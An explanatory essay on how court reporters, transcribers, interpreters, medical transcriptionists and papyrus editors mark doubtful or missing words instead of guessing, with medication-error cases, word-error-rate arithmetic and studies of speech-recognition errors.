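# How transcribers and interpreters signal uncertainty instead of guessing, and what AI models can learn from them

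## Why is a guess in a transcript worse than a gap?

Courts, hospitals and legislatures rely on transcribers and interpreters, who sometimes can't make out a word because of noise, a bad line, an unfamiliar name or two people talking at once. The standard responses in these professions are to ask the speaker, leave a visible gap, or write the most likely word and mark it as doubtful. Professional rules warn against writing the most likely word without marking it. When speech is hard to make out, speech recognition software generally produces plausible text, although researchers have begun to train systems that leave gaps.

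### One dose, heard two ways

English speakers easily confuse "fifteen" with "fifty", and in medicine that can injure someone. *Improving the Safety of Telephone or Verbal Orders* (Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory, 2006) describes a physician who called in an order for 15 mg of intravenous hydralazine, a drug that lowers blood pressure, every two hours. The nurse heard 50 mg and gave that dose. The patient's heart raced and blood pressure dropped significantly.

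Judging by the account, that nurse had no doubt about the number. Suppose instead that the physician records the same order, and a typist replays it several times but still cannot tell which of the two numbers the physician said.

The typist can write "hydralazine 50 mg". This is a silent guess, an uncertain word written as if it were certain. The typist knows the dose was uncertain, but later readers of the chart won't. They treat unmarked text as reliable, so they will trust the guess as much as the patient's date of birth.

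The typist can instead write "hydralazine ____ mg". The blank is a gap mark, which shows that something was there but the typist did not capture it. Nobody can give the drug without knowing the dose, so someone has to call the physician. The call may delay treatment, but a delay is usually better than giving more than three times the intended dose.

A reading marked as doubtful, such as "hydralazine 50 mg (?)", gives the reader the typist's best evidence and shows that the typist was unsure. This seems clearly useful for a surname, which the reader can check against a list, but riskier for a dose, because a hurried reader may use the number and overlook the question mark.

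An omitted number still needs a blank to mark the gap. *Verbatim Transcription* (2006), a position statement from the Association for Healthcare Documentation Integrity (AHDI), the American body for medical transcription, warns transcriptionists never to "close up" the space where an unintelligible word belongs, because the transcript then looks complete.

If the physician is still on the line, it is best to ask. NCC MERP, an American council on medication errors, recommends saying such a dose twice, as "fifty milligrams" and then "five zero milligrams". Repeating orders does seem to reduce errors. In a study at Cincinnati Children's Hospital, summarised by the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory, residents typed 70 spoken orders into a computer during ward rounds, with an error rate of 9.1%. When the residents read each order back before leaving the room, which took seconds, the researchers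 found no errors in 75 orders. The study was a small before-and-after comparison at one hospital, and most of the original errors would not have affected patient safety.

Asking the speaker to confirm can also fail. ISMP Canada (2006), a medication safety organisation, describes how a nurse took a telephone order for a fentanyl drip at 5,200 micrograms per hour and read it back to the anesthesiologist several times. The anesthesiologist had meant 50 to 100. Presumably "fifty-two hundred" sounded enough like "fifty to a hundred" that each read-back seemed to confirm the order, which is a good reason to say digits one at a time. People also often skip the read-back. In a 2017 survey that Patient Safety Solutions describes in *Reminder on Telephone or Verbal Orders* (2020), 45% of those who received spoken orders said they read them back less than half the time.

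A wrong number in finished text can be copied into other documents and acted on. *Transcription error results in medication dose that is fatal*, by Rubin, Russell and Cohn, describes the case of a 59-year-old Alabama woman whose physician prescribed 8 units of insulin. The typed discharge summary listed 80. The physician had not yet reviewed or signed the summary, but a nurse copied the dose from it onto an admission order that bore the physician's signature, so the order looked valid. Staff at a rehabilitation facility gave her 80 units, and she died eight days later. A jury awarded her family $140 million, which the hospital called excessive, according to the Associated Press report *Alabama hospital pays damages for patient death* (2012).

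Accounts differ on how the error arose. Rubin and colleagues attribute it to employees of subcontractors in India, while The Joint Commission, in *Speech recognition technology translates to patient risk* (2015), presents it as a speech recognition case in which the summary went abroad for editing. Neither reports whether anyone was unsure of the number, so the error may not have been a guess. But it shows what can happen to an unmarked error once other people rely on the page. If the number had been left blank, the nurse would very likely have stopped copying.

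### Who can still ask

When transcribers or interpreters miss a word, their options depend mostly on whether they can still ask the speaker and whether they have a recording to replay.

A court stenographer types testimony live, with the speaker in the room. *Court Reporters and Simultaneous Captioners*, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, lists asking people to clarify inaudible testimony among the job's ordinary duties. There may be no audio recording. The stenographer's notes record what the stenographer typed, not the sound, so a mishearing stays in them.

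Some proceedings are recorded digitally instead, and someone types the transcript later. This transcriber can replay a word as often as necessary, but usually can't ask the witness to repeat it because the witness has gone home. If the word is still unclear after many replays, the transcriber has to mark it as unclear in the transcript.

Medical transcriptionists also work from a voice file. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics in *Medical Transcriptionists*, they now most commonly listen to it while correcting a draft produced by speech recognition. The Joint Commission cites a 2018 count by Zhou and colleagues of 7.4 errors per 100 words in such drafts, and 0.4 per 100 after a specialist's review. Transcriptionists cannot interrupt the dictation, but they can leave a blank for the physician to fill in when reviewing the report. AHDI's *Healthcare Documentation Quality Assessment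 and Management Best Practices* (2025) notes that outsourced reports frequently contain more blanks, and that outside staff typically have less access to the patient's record and to the person who dictated.

Interpreters have fewer ways than transcribers to check what they heard. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, a consecutive interpreter waits until the speaker has stopped and then conveys the message, generally with the help of notes. The pause is a natural moment to ask the speaker to repeat something. A simultaneous interpreter talks while the speaker is still talking, and can rarely stop a speech to check one figure. Some settings are recorded, but a recording is little help in the moment because the next sentence has already started.

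### Why wrong words look right

A typist stuck between two numbers knows it, but people often guess without realizing it. In a well-known experiment, the psychologist Richard Warren replaced the first "s" of "legislatures" in a recorded sentence with a cough. Listeners could not place the cough exactly and reported that every speech sound was present, as *Missing phonemes are perceptually restored but differently by native and non-native listeners* recounts. When there was a silence instead, listeners could locate it accurately, according to *Phonemic restoration in Alzheimer's disease and semantic dementia*. A dropout on the line is therefore fairly easy to notice, but speech lost under the sound of a slammed door may not be.

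Context determines what the listener hears in such a gap. *Lasting effects of the COVID-19 pandemic on language processing* gives the example of a word that begins with noise and ends in "-ask", which people restore as "mask" or "task" depending on the surrounding words and their expectations. *Perceptual restoration of masked speech in human cortex* reports recordings taken directly from the cortex, which show the brain's hearing areas filling in the missing speech in real time. Activity in a separate language area comes first and predicts which word the person will report, so expectation affects what the listener hears before there is anything to doubt. This limits any rule about marking doubtful words, since a worker can mark only the ones that feel doubtful.

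Speech recognition systems also fill in words from context. They combine the sound with language patterns learned in training, so the text tends to be fluent even when the sound is unclear. *Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions* (Sailor, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much six models relied on the sound of each word. The researchers took words that a model had transcribed correctly, replaced the sound of each with silence, and recorded how far the model's probability for that word fell. They then had the model transcribe the altered audio. The models still wrote the correct word 76–83% of the time for the 20% of words whose probability depended least on their own sound, compared with about 1% of the time for the 20% that depended on it most.

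Even when context usually supplies the right word, guessing hides where the errors might be. Suppose a report has ten doubtful words, and the transcriber can guess nine of them correctly from context. If the transcriber guesses all ten, the reader would have to check the whole recording to find the one error. Marking the doubtful words reduces that to ten places to check.

Context also helps least with some of the words that matter most. A sentence about a dose of hydralazine makes as much sense with "fifteen" as with "fifty". The Joint Commission's examples of speech recognition errors include 40 mg of the drug Lasix transcribed as 400 mg, and "had no episodes of unconsciousness" transcribed without the "no". Both errors read as normal English. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *RAS*, call such transcripts "plausible-but-wrong" and suggest that their readability may make reviewers less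 vigilant.

Some hospitals have tried to address the problem with a general warning. ECRI's *Can We Ensure Medication Safety with the Use of Speech Recognition Software?* reproduces one with a request that readers "recognize, using context, where substitutions have occurred". But the software used context to produce the wrong word, so that word will often fit. In a case from the same article, a pharmacist did catch an order for procarbazine, a chemotherapy drug, in place of prochlorperazine. The pharmacist noticed the error because the patient's record showed no history of cancer.

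In the most extreme cases, a system writes a transcript for audio that contains no intelligible speech. This is a form of hallucination, which is fluent output that the recording, page or facts do not support. *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (Sayed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines it for speech recognition as fluent text unrelated to the speech the system receives. The benchmark *HalluAudio* (2026) includes one such clip. Some models abstained, but many wrote specific transcripts, from everyday remarks to long passages on irrelevant subjects.

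### Counting errors

Transcription errors come in three kinds. A substitution is a wrong word, an omission is a missing word (speech researchers usually call it a deletion), and an insertion is an extra word. Word error rate, or WER, the standard measure of speech recognition, adds them up and divides by the number of words in the correct text:

WER = (substitutions + omissions + insertions) / words in the correct text

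Take the six-word order "give fifteen milligrams every two hours". Scoring programs commonly ignore capitals and punctuation, which gives these results:

| Transcript | Errors | WER |
| --- | --- | --- |
| give fifty milligrams every two hours | 1 substitution | 17% |
| give milligrams every two hours | 1 omission | 17% |
| give fifteen milligrams every twenty two hours | 1 insertion | 17% |
| give (INDISCERNIBLE) milligrams every two hours | 1 substitution | 17% |
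| give fifty (?) milligrams every two hours | 1 substitution | 17% |

The gap scores as badly as the overdose, and guessing scores better on average because some guesses are right. If a one-word guess has probability *p* of being right, it adds an average of (1 − *p*)/6 to the WER, while a gap always adds 1/6. Anyone who cares only about WER should therefore guess every time, even if only one guess in a hundred is right. Huang and colleagues point out more generally that WER and related metrics assume forced transcription, in which the system has to commit to words throughout.

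WER also doesn't show which kind of error a system makes. In *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) point out that a transcript of an eleven-sentence dictation can have a 9% error rate because small slips are scattered throughout, or because ten sentences are perfect and the eleventh is missing. In their tests, two commercial systems, from Zoom and OpenAI, had nearly equal error rates on English read in a quiet room, at 7.4% and 7.3%. On whispered English, Zoom's system left out 28% of the words and OpenAI's 1%. The whispered test used only one speaker, but the team also found large differences between systems in how many whispered words they lost across 107 other speakers.

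WER does not measure calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the statement is right. If a transcriber labels a hundred words "70% sure", the labels are well calibrated if about seventy are correct and overconfident if only forty are. Working transcripts seldom contain percentages, but leaving a word unmarked implies near certainty, even when the transcriber has silently guessed between "fifteen" and "fifty" and the choice may be a coin toss. A transcriber who marks words as unclear when a competent worker could have made them out is also poorly calibrated, but underconfident. Two transcripts with the same words will have identical word error rates even if one has a question mark beside every mistake and the other has no marks.

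## How are gaps and doubtful words marked in a written transcript?

Court transcripts use a small set of standard marks for speech that the transcriber could not fully capture. Arizona's *Manual of Transcript Procedures*, in effect from July 2026, covers the main ones. Its basic rule is that transcribers must make every effort to work out what the speaker said "without guessing".

Courtroom recording systems commonly store each microphone on its own channel, and Arizona transcribers have to isolate the channels before they give up on a passage. If a lawyer coughs over a witness's answer, the answer may be unintelligible in the combined audio but clear on the witness's own channel.

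### What each mark adds

If isolating the channels doesn't help, the transcriber writes the gap mark (INDISCERNIBLE) and may add a reason. The reason helps others judge whether to try again, since words under a loud cough may be impossible to recover, but a second listener might well make out a mumble.

NO AUDIBLE RESPONSE means that someone asked a question and the recording contains no answer. Suppose a judge asks a defendant, "Do you understand the rights you are giving up?" and the transcript has NO AUDIBLE RESPONSE. The defendant may have sat in silence or may have nodded, and a transcriber with only the audio can't tell which. (INDISCERNIBLE) would instead mean that the defendant said something, which may have been "yes". Under the Judicial Conference's *Guide to Judiciary Policy*, which sets the transcript format for US federal courts, the lawyers and sometimes the judge are responsible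 for noting any significant gesture for the record. If they mention a nod, the transcript can include "(Nods head up and down)".

Transcribers write (PHONETIC) after a word, usually a name, that they have spelled by ear. The doubt is normally about the spelling. Atomic Scribe, a transcription company, has its transcribers write [ph] when they are sure they heard a word correctly but unsure how to spell it. A reader who sees "Kowalchek (PHONETIC)" should therefore try a witness list before going back to the recording. *Creating the Best Transcript Possible*, from the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah, advises lawyers to give the court reporter names and technical terms before the trial, which can prevent some of these marks.

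(SIC), Latin for "thus", confirms that the speaker really did say something that looks like a typing error, so it is almost the opposite of a mark of doubt. *Transcriber Tips / Usage Notes*, from AAERT, the American association for electronic court reporters and transcribers, gives the example of a witness who claims to have been born in 1897. AAERT wants transcribers to use the mark sparingly. A witness who thinks that New York is the capital of the United States has made an ordinary mistake, which needs no mark. But if the witness says "Wastington", readers will blame the typist unless the mark follows.

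Transcribers use the label UNIDENTIFIED SPEAKER to mark doubt about who spoke, as distinct from doubt about the words. According to the Michigan Courts' *Top Ten Things Judges and Attorneys Can Do for Accurate Transcript Production*, a similar label, "unknown speaker", is used when people in the public gallery speak without giving their names.

NAJIT, the American association of court interpreters and translators, has a more detailed system for foreign-language recordings used as evidence. Under its *General Guidelines and Requirements for Transcription Translation in a Legal Setting*, transcribers distinguish voices but do not identify them. The first man to speak is labelled MV1, for "male voice 1", and the next is MV2. If it is unclear which man is talking, the transcriber writes MV without a number, and a voice of uncertain sex can be labelled UV. A reader can then follow one unknown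 man through a conversation without the transcriber claiming to know who he is. If the client insists on real names, the cover page should state that someone other than the transcriber matched them to the voices.

Marking a gap can itself be a mistake. Arizona's manual lists "incorrect indiscernibles" as a class of transcript error, which presumably covers words marked indiscernible that a competent transcriber could have made out. Without this category, a careless transcriber could obey the rule against guessing by marking every difficult passage indiscernible.

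The federal policy puts more pressure on transcribers to avoid gaps. It calls incomplete records "unacceptable in a court of law" and allows "indiscernible" or "inaudible" only when transcription is impossible. That passage doesn't warn against guessing, although the policy elsewhere requires an accurate record of the words spoken. Guessing is the easiest way to reduce gaps, so Arizona's approach of telling transcribers both to avoid gaps and not to guess seems safer.

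Arizona transcribers must also report bad recordings. A gap mark helps only that transcript's readers, but a report may get a faulty microphone fixed before the next hearing.

### The marks in a short exchange

Suppose a court has recorded a hearing about a car accident, and a transcriber is typing it up a week later. This invented example uses the Arizona marks:

| On the recording | In the transcript |
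| --- | --- |
| A lawyer asks who was driving. The witness clearly says a name that the transcriber has never seen written down. | It was Dale Kowalchek (PHONETIC). |
| The lawyer asks where the car was going. A cough covers the street name on every channel. | Toward (INDISCERNIBLE - COUGHING) Street. |
| The lawyer asks for the date. The witness clearly gives one that does not exist. | The 31st of June (SIC). |
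| The lawyer asks whether the driver had been drinking. Nobody makes a sound for four seconds. | NO AUDIBLE RESPONSE |
| A voice that the transcriber cannot place speaks up. | UNIDENTIFIED SPEAKER: Yes, he had. |

A transcriber could make this page much easier to read by guessing. They might write that the car was heading toward Mill Street, because another witness mentioned Mill Street earlier, and date the accident to the 30th of June. The worst guess would be to attribute the last line to the witness. The line fits the question perfectly, but a spectator may have said it, and the guess would turn it into sworn testimony that the driver had been drinking.

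### When the reporter can interrupt

A California reporter typing the same hearing live would not be allowed to leave a gap for the street name. The Court Reporters Board of California's *How to Interrupt Proceedings*, a guidance note approved in 2015, reserves "(Inaudible)" for transcripts of audio recordings, so a live reporter who misses something has to interrupt.

Reporters commonly interrupt because someone is speaking too fast or over someone else, because they did not understand a word, or because the lawyers have resumed their questions while the reporter is still marking an exhibit. The reporter should wait for a natural pause if possible, then raise both hands to shoulder height, clearly away from the machine, and say, "Stop. We are off the record." The gesture presumably lets everyone see that the reporter has stopped typing.

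To resume, the reporter can say "This is what I have right now" and read back the last clear passage in the notes, or ask the speaker to repeat the last thing said. Reading back seems better when the reporter doesn't know how much is missing, because everyone then hears where the record stops. In court, the reporter makes the request through the judge: "Your Honor, could we have Ms. Smith repeat what she just said?"

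When a court reporter interrupts to clarify what was said, the transcript may include the note "(Reporter interrupts for clarification of the record.)". The note shows that the reporter dealt with a problem on the spot, so readers need not suspect that testimony is missing. Reporters can also add themselves to the transcript as speakers, but typing while talking is extremely hard, so this only works for something as short as "Excuse me?"

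Whether the speaker is still present matters so much because asking a witness takes seconds, while a gap that a reporter typed live would be harder to fill later. The stenographer's notes contain no sound to replay. Even if the reporter has made a backup recording, the California board warns against relying on it to produce the transcript, since the notes are the official record. The federal policy makes a similar distinction, as its passage on "indiscernible" and "inaudible" speech applies to electronic sound recordings.

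When a court reporter interrupts, it can help the people in the courtroom as well as the record. The U.S. District Court for the District of Utah advises lawyers that if the reporter can't hear and understand, the judge and jury can't either. This is probably too strong, since a juror may be sitting closer to the witness, but if an attentive professional missed a word, other people probably did too.

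Interrupting breaks up a line of questioning and can annoy people, and a witness who has to repeat an answer may word it differently. In the Bar Association of San Francisco's *Silent No More*, the retired reporter Ana Fatima Costa describes lawyers who talk at more than 300 words per minute and think that reporters who interrupt are incompetent. California's licensing exam requires 200 words per minute, and a reporter working at exactly that speed would miss more than a third of what such a lawyer said.

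The weak point of the California rule is that a reporter who misses a word and does not dare to interrupt can only leave the word out or guess it, because the rule forbids writing (Inaudible). The reader will not notice either. So the ban on gap marks produces a better record only if reporters speak up. Costa warns that they can lose their licences if they don't, although the board's note is guidance and not itself a basis for discipline.

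The Utah court points out that an audio system gives no alert when the record is unclear. A person operating the equipment can interrupt, and the Michigan Courts advise judges that this will sometimes be necessary. If nobody does, the transcriber has to deal with the unclear passage. Amy Shankleton-Novess, an electronic court recorder, warns lawyers that if they wander out of microphone range, the transcript of their closing argument will have a gap. Even if the jury heard every word and was persuaded, a court of appeals may have the final say, and its transcript will be missing some of those words.

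The title page of a federal transcript must state the recording method, so readers can check how it was made. A page without gaps is more reassuring if a stenographer produced it, because the stenographer could have asked about any doubtful word.

### Which word to use, and how sure to be

AAERT recommends "indiscernible" for most gaps. "Inaudible" means that the speech can't be heard, but usually the transcriber can hear it and just can't make out the words. "Unintelligible" suggests gibberish, which AAERT considers "a bit insulting". AAERT compares an indiscernible word to a person in a photograph whom the viewer can see but does not recognise, though someone else may know her name.

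Other transcribers don't keep to this distinction. Shankleton-Novess lists all three words as alternatives for the same gap. Atomic Scribe uses [Inaudible] for anything its transcribers can't make out, and NAJIT uses [U/I], which stands for "unintelligible". So a reader can't conclude much from the choice of word unless the transcript defines it. NAJIT asks transcribers to attach a key to their abbreviations.

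Before leaving a gap, a transcriber can ask someone else. AAERT considers a second opinion always wise and notes that even sounding out the passage to a colleague over the phone may solve the problem.

Under NAJIT's guidelines, the rule of thumb for forensic recordings is an hour of work for each minute of audio, including the translation. Transcribers replay difficult passages at different volumes, speeds and tone settings, and sometimes take a break before trying again. When further listening yields little, they play the recording through at normal speed with standard settings, in case the adjustments distorted what they heard. If the client agrees, they may also consult people who know the case. The transcript must still contain only what the transcriber can hear, which is important because people who know the case may have strong expectations about what a suspect said.

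After all this, a word may still be neither clear nor completely lost. The federal test, whether transcription is "impossible", is hard to apply to a word that the transcriber has half heard. Atomic Scribe gives its transcribers percentages instead. This is one company's own rule, not a professional standard, and it works out as follows:

| How sure the transcriber is | What to write |
| --- | --- |
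| At least 95% | pistachios |
| At least 85%, but less than 95% | [Inaudible 00:04:32 sounds like: pistachios] |
| Less than 85% | [Inaudible 00:04:32] |

The numbers are the time in the recording, so a reader with the audio can go straight to the doubtful word. This makes a gap much easier to check than one marked only (INDISCERNIBLE).

The rule is strict. A well-calibrated transcriber who is 80% sure of each of a hundred words leaves gaps for all hundred, although about eighty of the guesses would have been right. The rule also lets some errors through, because words the transcriber is 96% sure of appear unmarked, and about one in twenty-five of them will be wrong.

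Transcribers may struggle to apply these percentages. Few could say whether they are 94% or 96% sure of a word, and the company's instructions do not explain how to judge it. In practice, the rule probably works as a rough instruction to leave a word unmarked only when there is hardly any doubt, and to offer a reading only when it is very likely right. The company also suggests going through the whole file a second time, since a word that was unclear at first may make sense after the transcriber has heard the rest. Many of its transcribers do this at 150% speed.

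### Finer marks for finer doubts

Federal court transcripts normally omit false starts and "uhms" unless leaving them out could change the meaning, so even a page with no marks is not a record of every sound. Punctuation can also involve an unmarked choice. In an example from AAERT, a witness says something like "and then I went you dirty rat". If the transcriber puts a full stop after "went", the witness leaves and then insults the lawyer, whereas a comma and quotation marks show that the witness is only reporting an earlier remark.

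Conversation analysts, who study how people talk to each other, need very detailed transcripts. Gail Jefferson's (2004) *Glossary of transcript symbols with an introduction* sets out several uses of parentheses. Empty parentheses mark talk the transcriber could not make out, and the width of the space reflects its length. A word in parentheses is a doubtful reading. Nonsense syllables in parentheses, such as "(blerf)", show roughly how the lost speech sounded. A crossed-out zero in parentheses means that the sound may not be speech.

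The length of a gap can matter a lot. In "I did (INDISCERNIBLE) sign it", a reader can't tell whether the missing speech is one short word, which might be "not", or a long, irrelevant aside.

Jefferson also shows why a transcriber might keep a reading that makes little sense. In a recorded therapy session, the therapist says something that could be "your father" or "it bothered". Another patient immediately asks, "He know your father?" The context clearly favours "father", and Jefferson thought the alternative so improbable that it was embarrassing to include. Jefferson writes, "I wished that I could unhear it," but the transcript includes both readings.

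The argument for keeping both readings is that the patient's question is evidence of what the patient heard, which may not be what the therapist said. In another of Jefferson's recordings, a man selling a plant says that it has buds, and his customer hears "bugs". A transcriber who always chose the reading that fitted the reply would erase such misunderstandings from the record. *Uncertain transcription*, a short guide to the current symbols, gives a standard form for these cases, with the two readings in parentheses, separated by a slash. Its example is a very soft word that could be either "but" or "good".

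Without such marks, readers can't tell whether the transcriber was unsure of a word. In a published transcript of the Watergate tapes, John Dean, President Nixon's lawyer, laughs and says that he would "almost hate to learn some of these things". Jefferson hears "also" instead of "almost", and suggests that the laughter made the word harder to understand. The published transcript notes the laugh but doesn't mark "almost" as doubtful.

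Editors of damaged inscriptions and papyri have a similar problem with letters. Since a 1931 meeting in Leiden, they have shared a set of signs called the Leiden Conventions. A dot under a letter means that some ink or carving survives but the reading is uncertain. On Papyri.info, a database of ancient documents, the dot marks letters that would be ambiguous out of context. Square brackets mean that the original letters are gone. Letters inside the brackets are the editor's restoration, while dots show the number of lost letters that nobody can restore. Papyri.info counts up to eight lost letters individually and treats any higher number as an estimate.

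*Guidelines for editing papyri*, by Fournet, Ast and colleagues, illustrates the signs with an invented tax receipt. One name in it, written here in English letters, is "Diosk[o]ṛos". The dot under the "r" means that the letter is damaged, and the brackets around the "o" mean that it is lost and the editor has supplied it. The other letters are secure. A reader who disagrees with the editor can see how much of the name is based on surviving ink.

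Court transcripts have no equivalent of the square brackets that papyrologists use for a word restored from context. If a door slams halfway through a number, the transcriber may be certain of "fif" but not the rest. A papyrologist could print "fif[...]", which would rule out every number that starts differently. A court transcriber who writes (INDISCERNIBLE) for the whole word is honest about the doubt but omits the part that was clear.

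Detailed marks are also easy to lose. In the Greek text of the receipt, several letters in the name of the taxpayer, Cornelius, have dots under them. The English translation keeps brackets for missing text and a question mark after one doubtful word, but "Cornelius" appears without dots, so someone who reads only the translation will take the name as certain.

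## Why do medical transcriptionists leave a blank?

A court transcript has to match what people said, but a medical report also has to be right about the patient, so medical transcriptionists leave blanks for more reasons than court transcribers do. In the quality toolkit that AHDI revised in May 2025, a blank can stand for "missing, incorrect, or questionable information". Transcriptionists may leave one for a word they couldn't hear over noise, for a drug name they heard clearly but can't find in any reference work, or for a detail that contradicts the rest of the dictation. Physicians sometimes ask for a blank so that they can add something later.

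AHDI describes leaving a blank as "a conscious decision" when the transcriptionist cannot verify the information. It says a "best guess" is "never appropriate" and that an accurate report matters more than a complete one. A wrong guess can harm the patient and cause expensive problems with billing, audits and lawsuits.

The ban on guessing makes more sense as a requirement to confirm unclear words than as a literal ban, which would be impossible to follow because everyone uses context to recognise words. AHDI itself tells transcriptionists to use "contextual clues" when they try to fill a blank. Writing a muffled drug name is hardly a guess if the name also appears in the patient's current medication list, but it is a guess if the name merely sounds like something a cardiologist might prescribe.

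### Filling a blank

Numbers can be ambiguous even on a good recording. Macios's *Guidelines for Better Dictation* reproduces a warning about physicians who read out laboratory values without naming each test. A sodium of 130 followed by a potassium of 3.6 can then sound like a single value, 133.6.

To resolve such doubts, AHDI recommends that the transcriptionist first replay the passage at slower and faster speeds, then look for the same information elsewhere in the report, and then check reference materials. Reference materials wouldn't help much here because 130 and 133.6 are both possible sodium levels. The patient's chart is more useful, if the transcriptionist has access to it. If the laboratory results show a sodium of 130 and a potassium of 3.6, no blank is needed. If they show a sodium of 138, the physician may have misspoken, and the transcriptionist has a discrepancy to report.

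If the chart doesn't provide the answer, the transcriptionist asks a quality reviewer or a more senior colleague. AHDI also wants transcriptionists to note any answer they get and update their sample reports, so that the same physician's habits don't lead to the same blank again.

Transcriptionists should fill as many blanks as they can before delivering the report. But AHDI "strongly" discourages them from trying to fill blanks that can't be resolved, presumably because someone who keeps trying after running out of evidence will end up guessing.

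Any remaining blank leads to a quality review or a query to the clinician. Transcriptionists can also flag a report so that someone must review it before the clinician signs. AHDI expects clinicians to resolve all blanks before signing, and hospitals can set up some electronic record systems to require this. If faulty equipment ruined the recording, the clinician may have to dictate the passage again.

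It is much better to catch a problem before a clinician signs a report than after. AHDI's *Healthcare Documentation Specialist Quality Review* (2025), a sample policy for hospitals, has clinicians correct errors in signed reports through an addendum, so someone who reads only the original text could still act on the error.

### When to correct and when to ask

Transcriptionists can also hear a sentence clearly and still doubt it. In 2006, some hospitals told them to type exactly what they heard and flag every discrepancy for the physician. AHDI opposed this in a position statement that year, arguing that trained transcriptionists should correct obvious slips themselves.

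Medical transcriptionists should fix grammar, slang and wrong terms when they are certain of the correction. When they are uncertain, they should point out the suspected error to the physician or a supervisor. If the change would be significant, especially if it could affect the medical meaning, they should leave a blank and flag it.

A physician might describe a fracture of the left wrist and then plan surgery on the right one. A court transcriber would type both words and might add (SIC). AHDI tells medical transcriptionists not to do this. That seems sensible, because "right wrist [sic]" would leave what may be the wrong side in a document that a surgeon will read. If the transcriptionist leaves a blank, the surgeon has to find out which wrist the physician meant.

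Transcriptionists have fairly little freedom to correct dictation. In the 2025 toolkit, writing a drug's generic name when the physician dictated the brand name is an "unauthorized substitution", which AHDI treats as a critical error unless the employer decides otherwise. Both names refer to the same drug, but the substitution changes what the physician chose to record.

AHDI's main objection to flagging everything is that it takes time and money. Each flagged report waits for the physician, which creates a backlog and delays billing. The position statement gives no figures, and AHDI represents transcriptionists, so it has an interest in having them trusted to edit. But physicians do make many mistakes when they dictate. *Error rates in physician dictation* (David, Chand and Sankaranarayanan, 2014) found about 315,000 errors per million dictations, or nearly one for every three reports. The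 figure is rough because no one checked the judgements of the transcriptionists who recorded the errors. If close to that many reports went back, physicians would spend much of their time approving trivial corrections, and might pay less attention when a flag concerned a dose.

### What a blank costs the transcriptionist

Employers score transcriptionists' work, and AHDI suggests a scale for doing so:

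| Type of error | Points off | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Critical | 3 | 15 mg for 50 mg; the wrong side of the body; not flagging a critical contradiction |
| Noncritical | 1 | a misspelled drug name; not flagging a less serious contradiction |
| Minor | 0 to 0.5 | a missing capital letter; an accidentally repeated phrase |

AHDI recommends a minimum score of 98. Under one of its two scoring methods, the reviewer subtracts points for each error from 100, regardless of the report's length. A single critical error lowers the score to 97, which fails the report. A report with two noncritical errors still passes, but a third makes it fail.

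The other method divides the points by the number of lines reviewed, multiplies by 100 and subtracts the result from 100. One critical error lowers the score by 3 points in a 100-line sample but by 1 point in a 300-line sample. Work with one such error passes if the sample has at least 150 lines. One AHDI worksheet covers 1,309 lines from a whole quarter and requires a score of 98.5. A transcriptionist could get six different doses wrong in those lines and still pass with 98.6. AHDI acknowledges that work with a critical error can pass under this method, but thinks the method may measure someone's skills more accurately. The first method seems clearly better for deciding whether a particular report is safe to use.

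Companies don't always apply the scale as AHDI intended. *Assessing Documentation Quality* (Chavis, 2018) quotes Dale Kivi, an executive at FutureNet, who accused some speech recognition vendors of ignoring inserted and omitted text in their quality scores. Kivi also pointed to reported scores such as 99.2, which are impossible if reviewers subtract whole numbers from 100. This evidence is weaker, since an average over several reports can come to 99.2. But if vendors do ignore omissions, their scores leave out one of the most common errors their software makes.

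AHDI's scale penalises transcriptionists for failing to flag some kinds of problems in a dictation. If a physician dictates that a patient "has weakness" and later that the patient's strength is normal, a transcriptionist who types both statements without flagging the contradiction loses points, even though every word is transcribed correctly.

AHDI doesn't explain when a reviewer should deduct points for a blank. It lists blanks under omitted text, a critical error with a 3-point deduction, and gives the example "X-ray shows pathologic fracture, no acute ___." Elsewhere it accepts that some blanks are legitimate, so it probably means only those that a competent transcriptionist could have filled. If reviewers deducted 3 points for every blank, they would reward guessing, as WER does.

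Sampling weakens the deterrent further. Reviewers check everything that new transcriptionists produce, but only a small share of experienced ones' work. In AHDI's worksheet, the 1,309 lines are 1.24% of the quarter's work. The Joint Commission's *Transcription translates to patient risk* (2015) reports an industry recommendation to review a random 1%. An experienced transcriptionist's wrong guess therefore has only about a one-in-a-hundred chance of being sampled, and the reviewer may then need the original recording to notice it. Because the clinician sees every blank, a transcriptionist who cared only about looking good would often guess. The rule therefore depends heavily on professional ethics, and AHDI calls guessing "dangerous, irresponsible, and unethical".

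AHDI also warns that too many blanks may mean a transcriptionist needs more training, or is avoiding research to get through more work. It prefers to respond with coaching and reserves tougher measures for rare cases.

Some employers have gone further and capped the number of blanks. Brenda Hurley, a past president of AHDI, complained to Macios that transcriptionists were "limited to the number of blanks we are allowed to leave". A cap seems worse than a penalty for unnecessary blanks, because it applies however unclear the recording is. A transcriptionist who reaches the cap while transcribing a mumbling physician has to guess any other words they can't make out.

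### What human review adds to a machine's draft

*Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) followed 217 notes by 144 physicians from the speech recognition draft to the signed version. The researchers made their own transcript of each recording and counted the differences between it and each version of the note. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note.

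| | Software's draft | After the transcriptionist | After the physician signed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Errors per 100 words | 7.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Clinically significant errors | 468 | 41 | 21 |
| Notes with a clinically significant error | 63.6% | 14.7% | 7.8% |

Transcriptionists reduced clinically significant errors by about 91%, and physicians then roughly halved what was left. The true error counts are probably somewhat higher, because the researchers consulted the transcriptionist's version while making their own transcript and may have repeated some of its mistakes. Also, when two people marked errors independently, each missed about a fifth of those the other found.

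The physicians dictated these notes in 2016, and all the drafts came from one company's system, so the 7.4% error rate is weak evidence about current software. The benefit of having a second person check the draft against the recording may have changed less than the error rate. But fewer notes now get that check, so fewer pass through someone whose job includes leaving a blank. Zhou reports in *NLP to Improve Accuracy and Quality of Dictated Medical Documents* that by the end of the project in 2019, physicians at both organisations mainly dictated straight into the record and edited the text themselves.

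The transcriptionists in the study typically marked unintelligible words with "??__??", and 16 of the 217 notes still contained such marks after physicians had signed them. In three of these, the missing word was clinically significant. Zhou and colleagues suggest that physicians may lack the time to review their notes even superficially. The researchers found no sign that the gaps had carried over into later documents.

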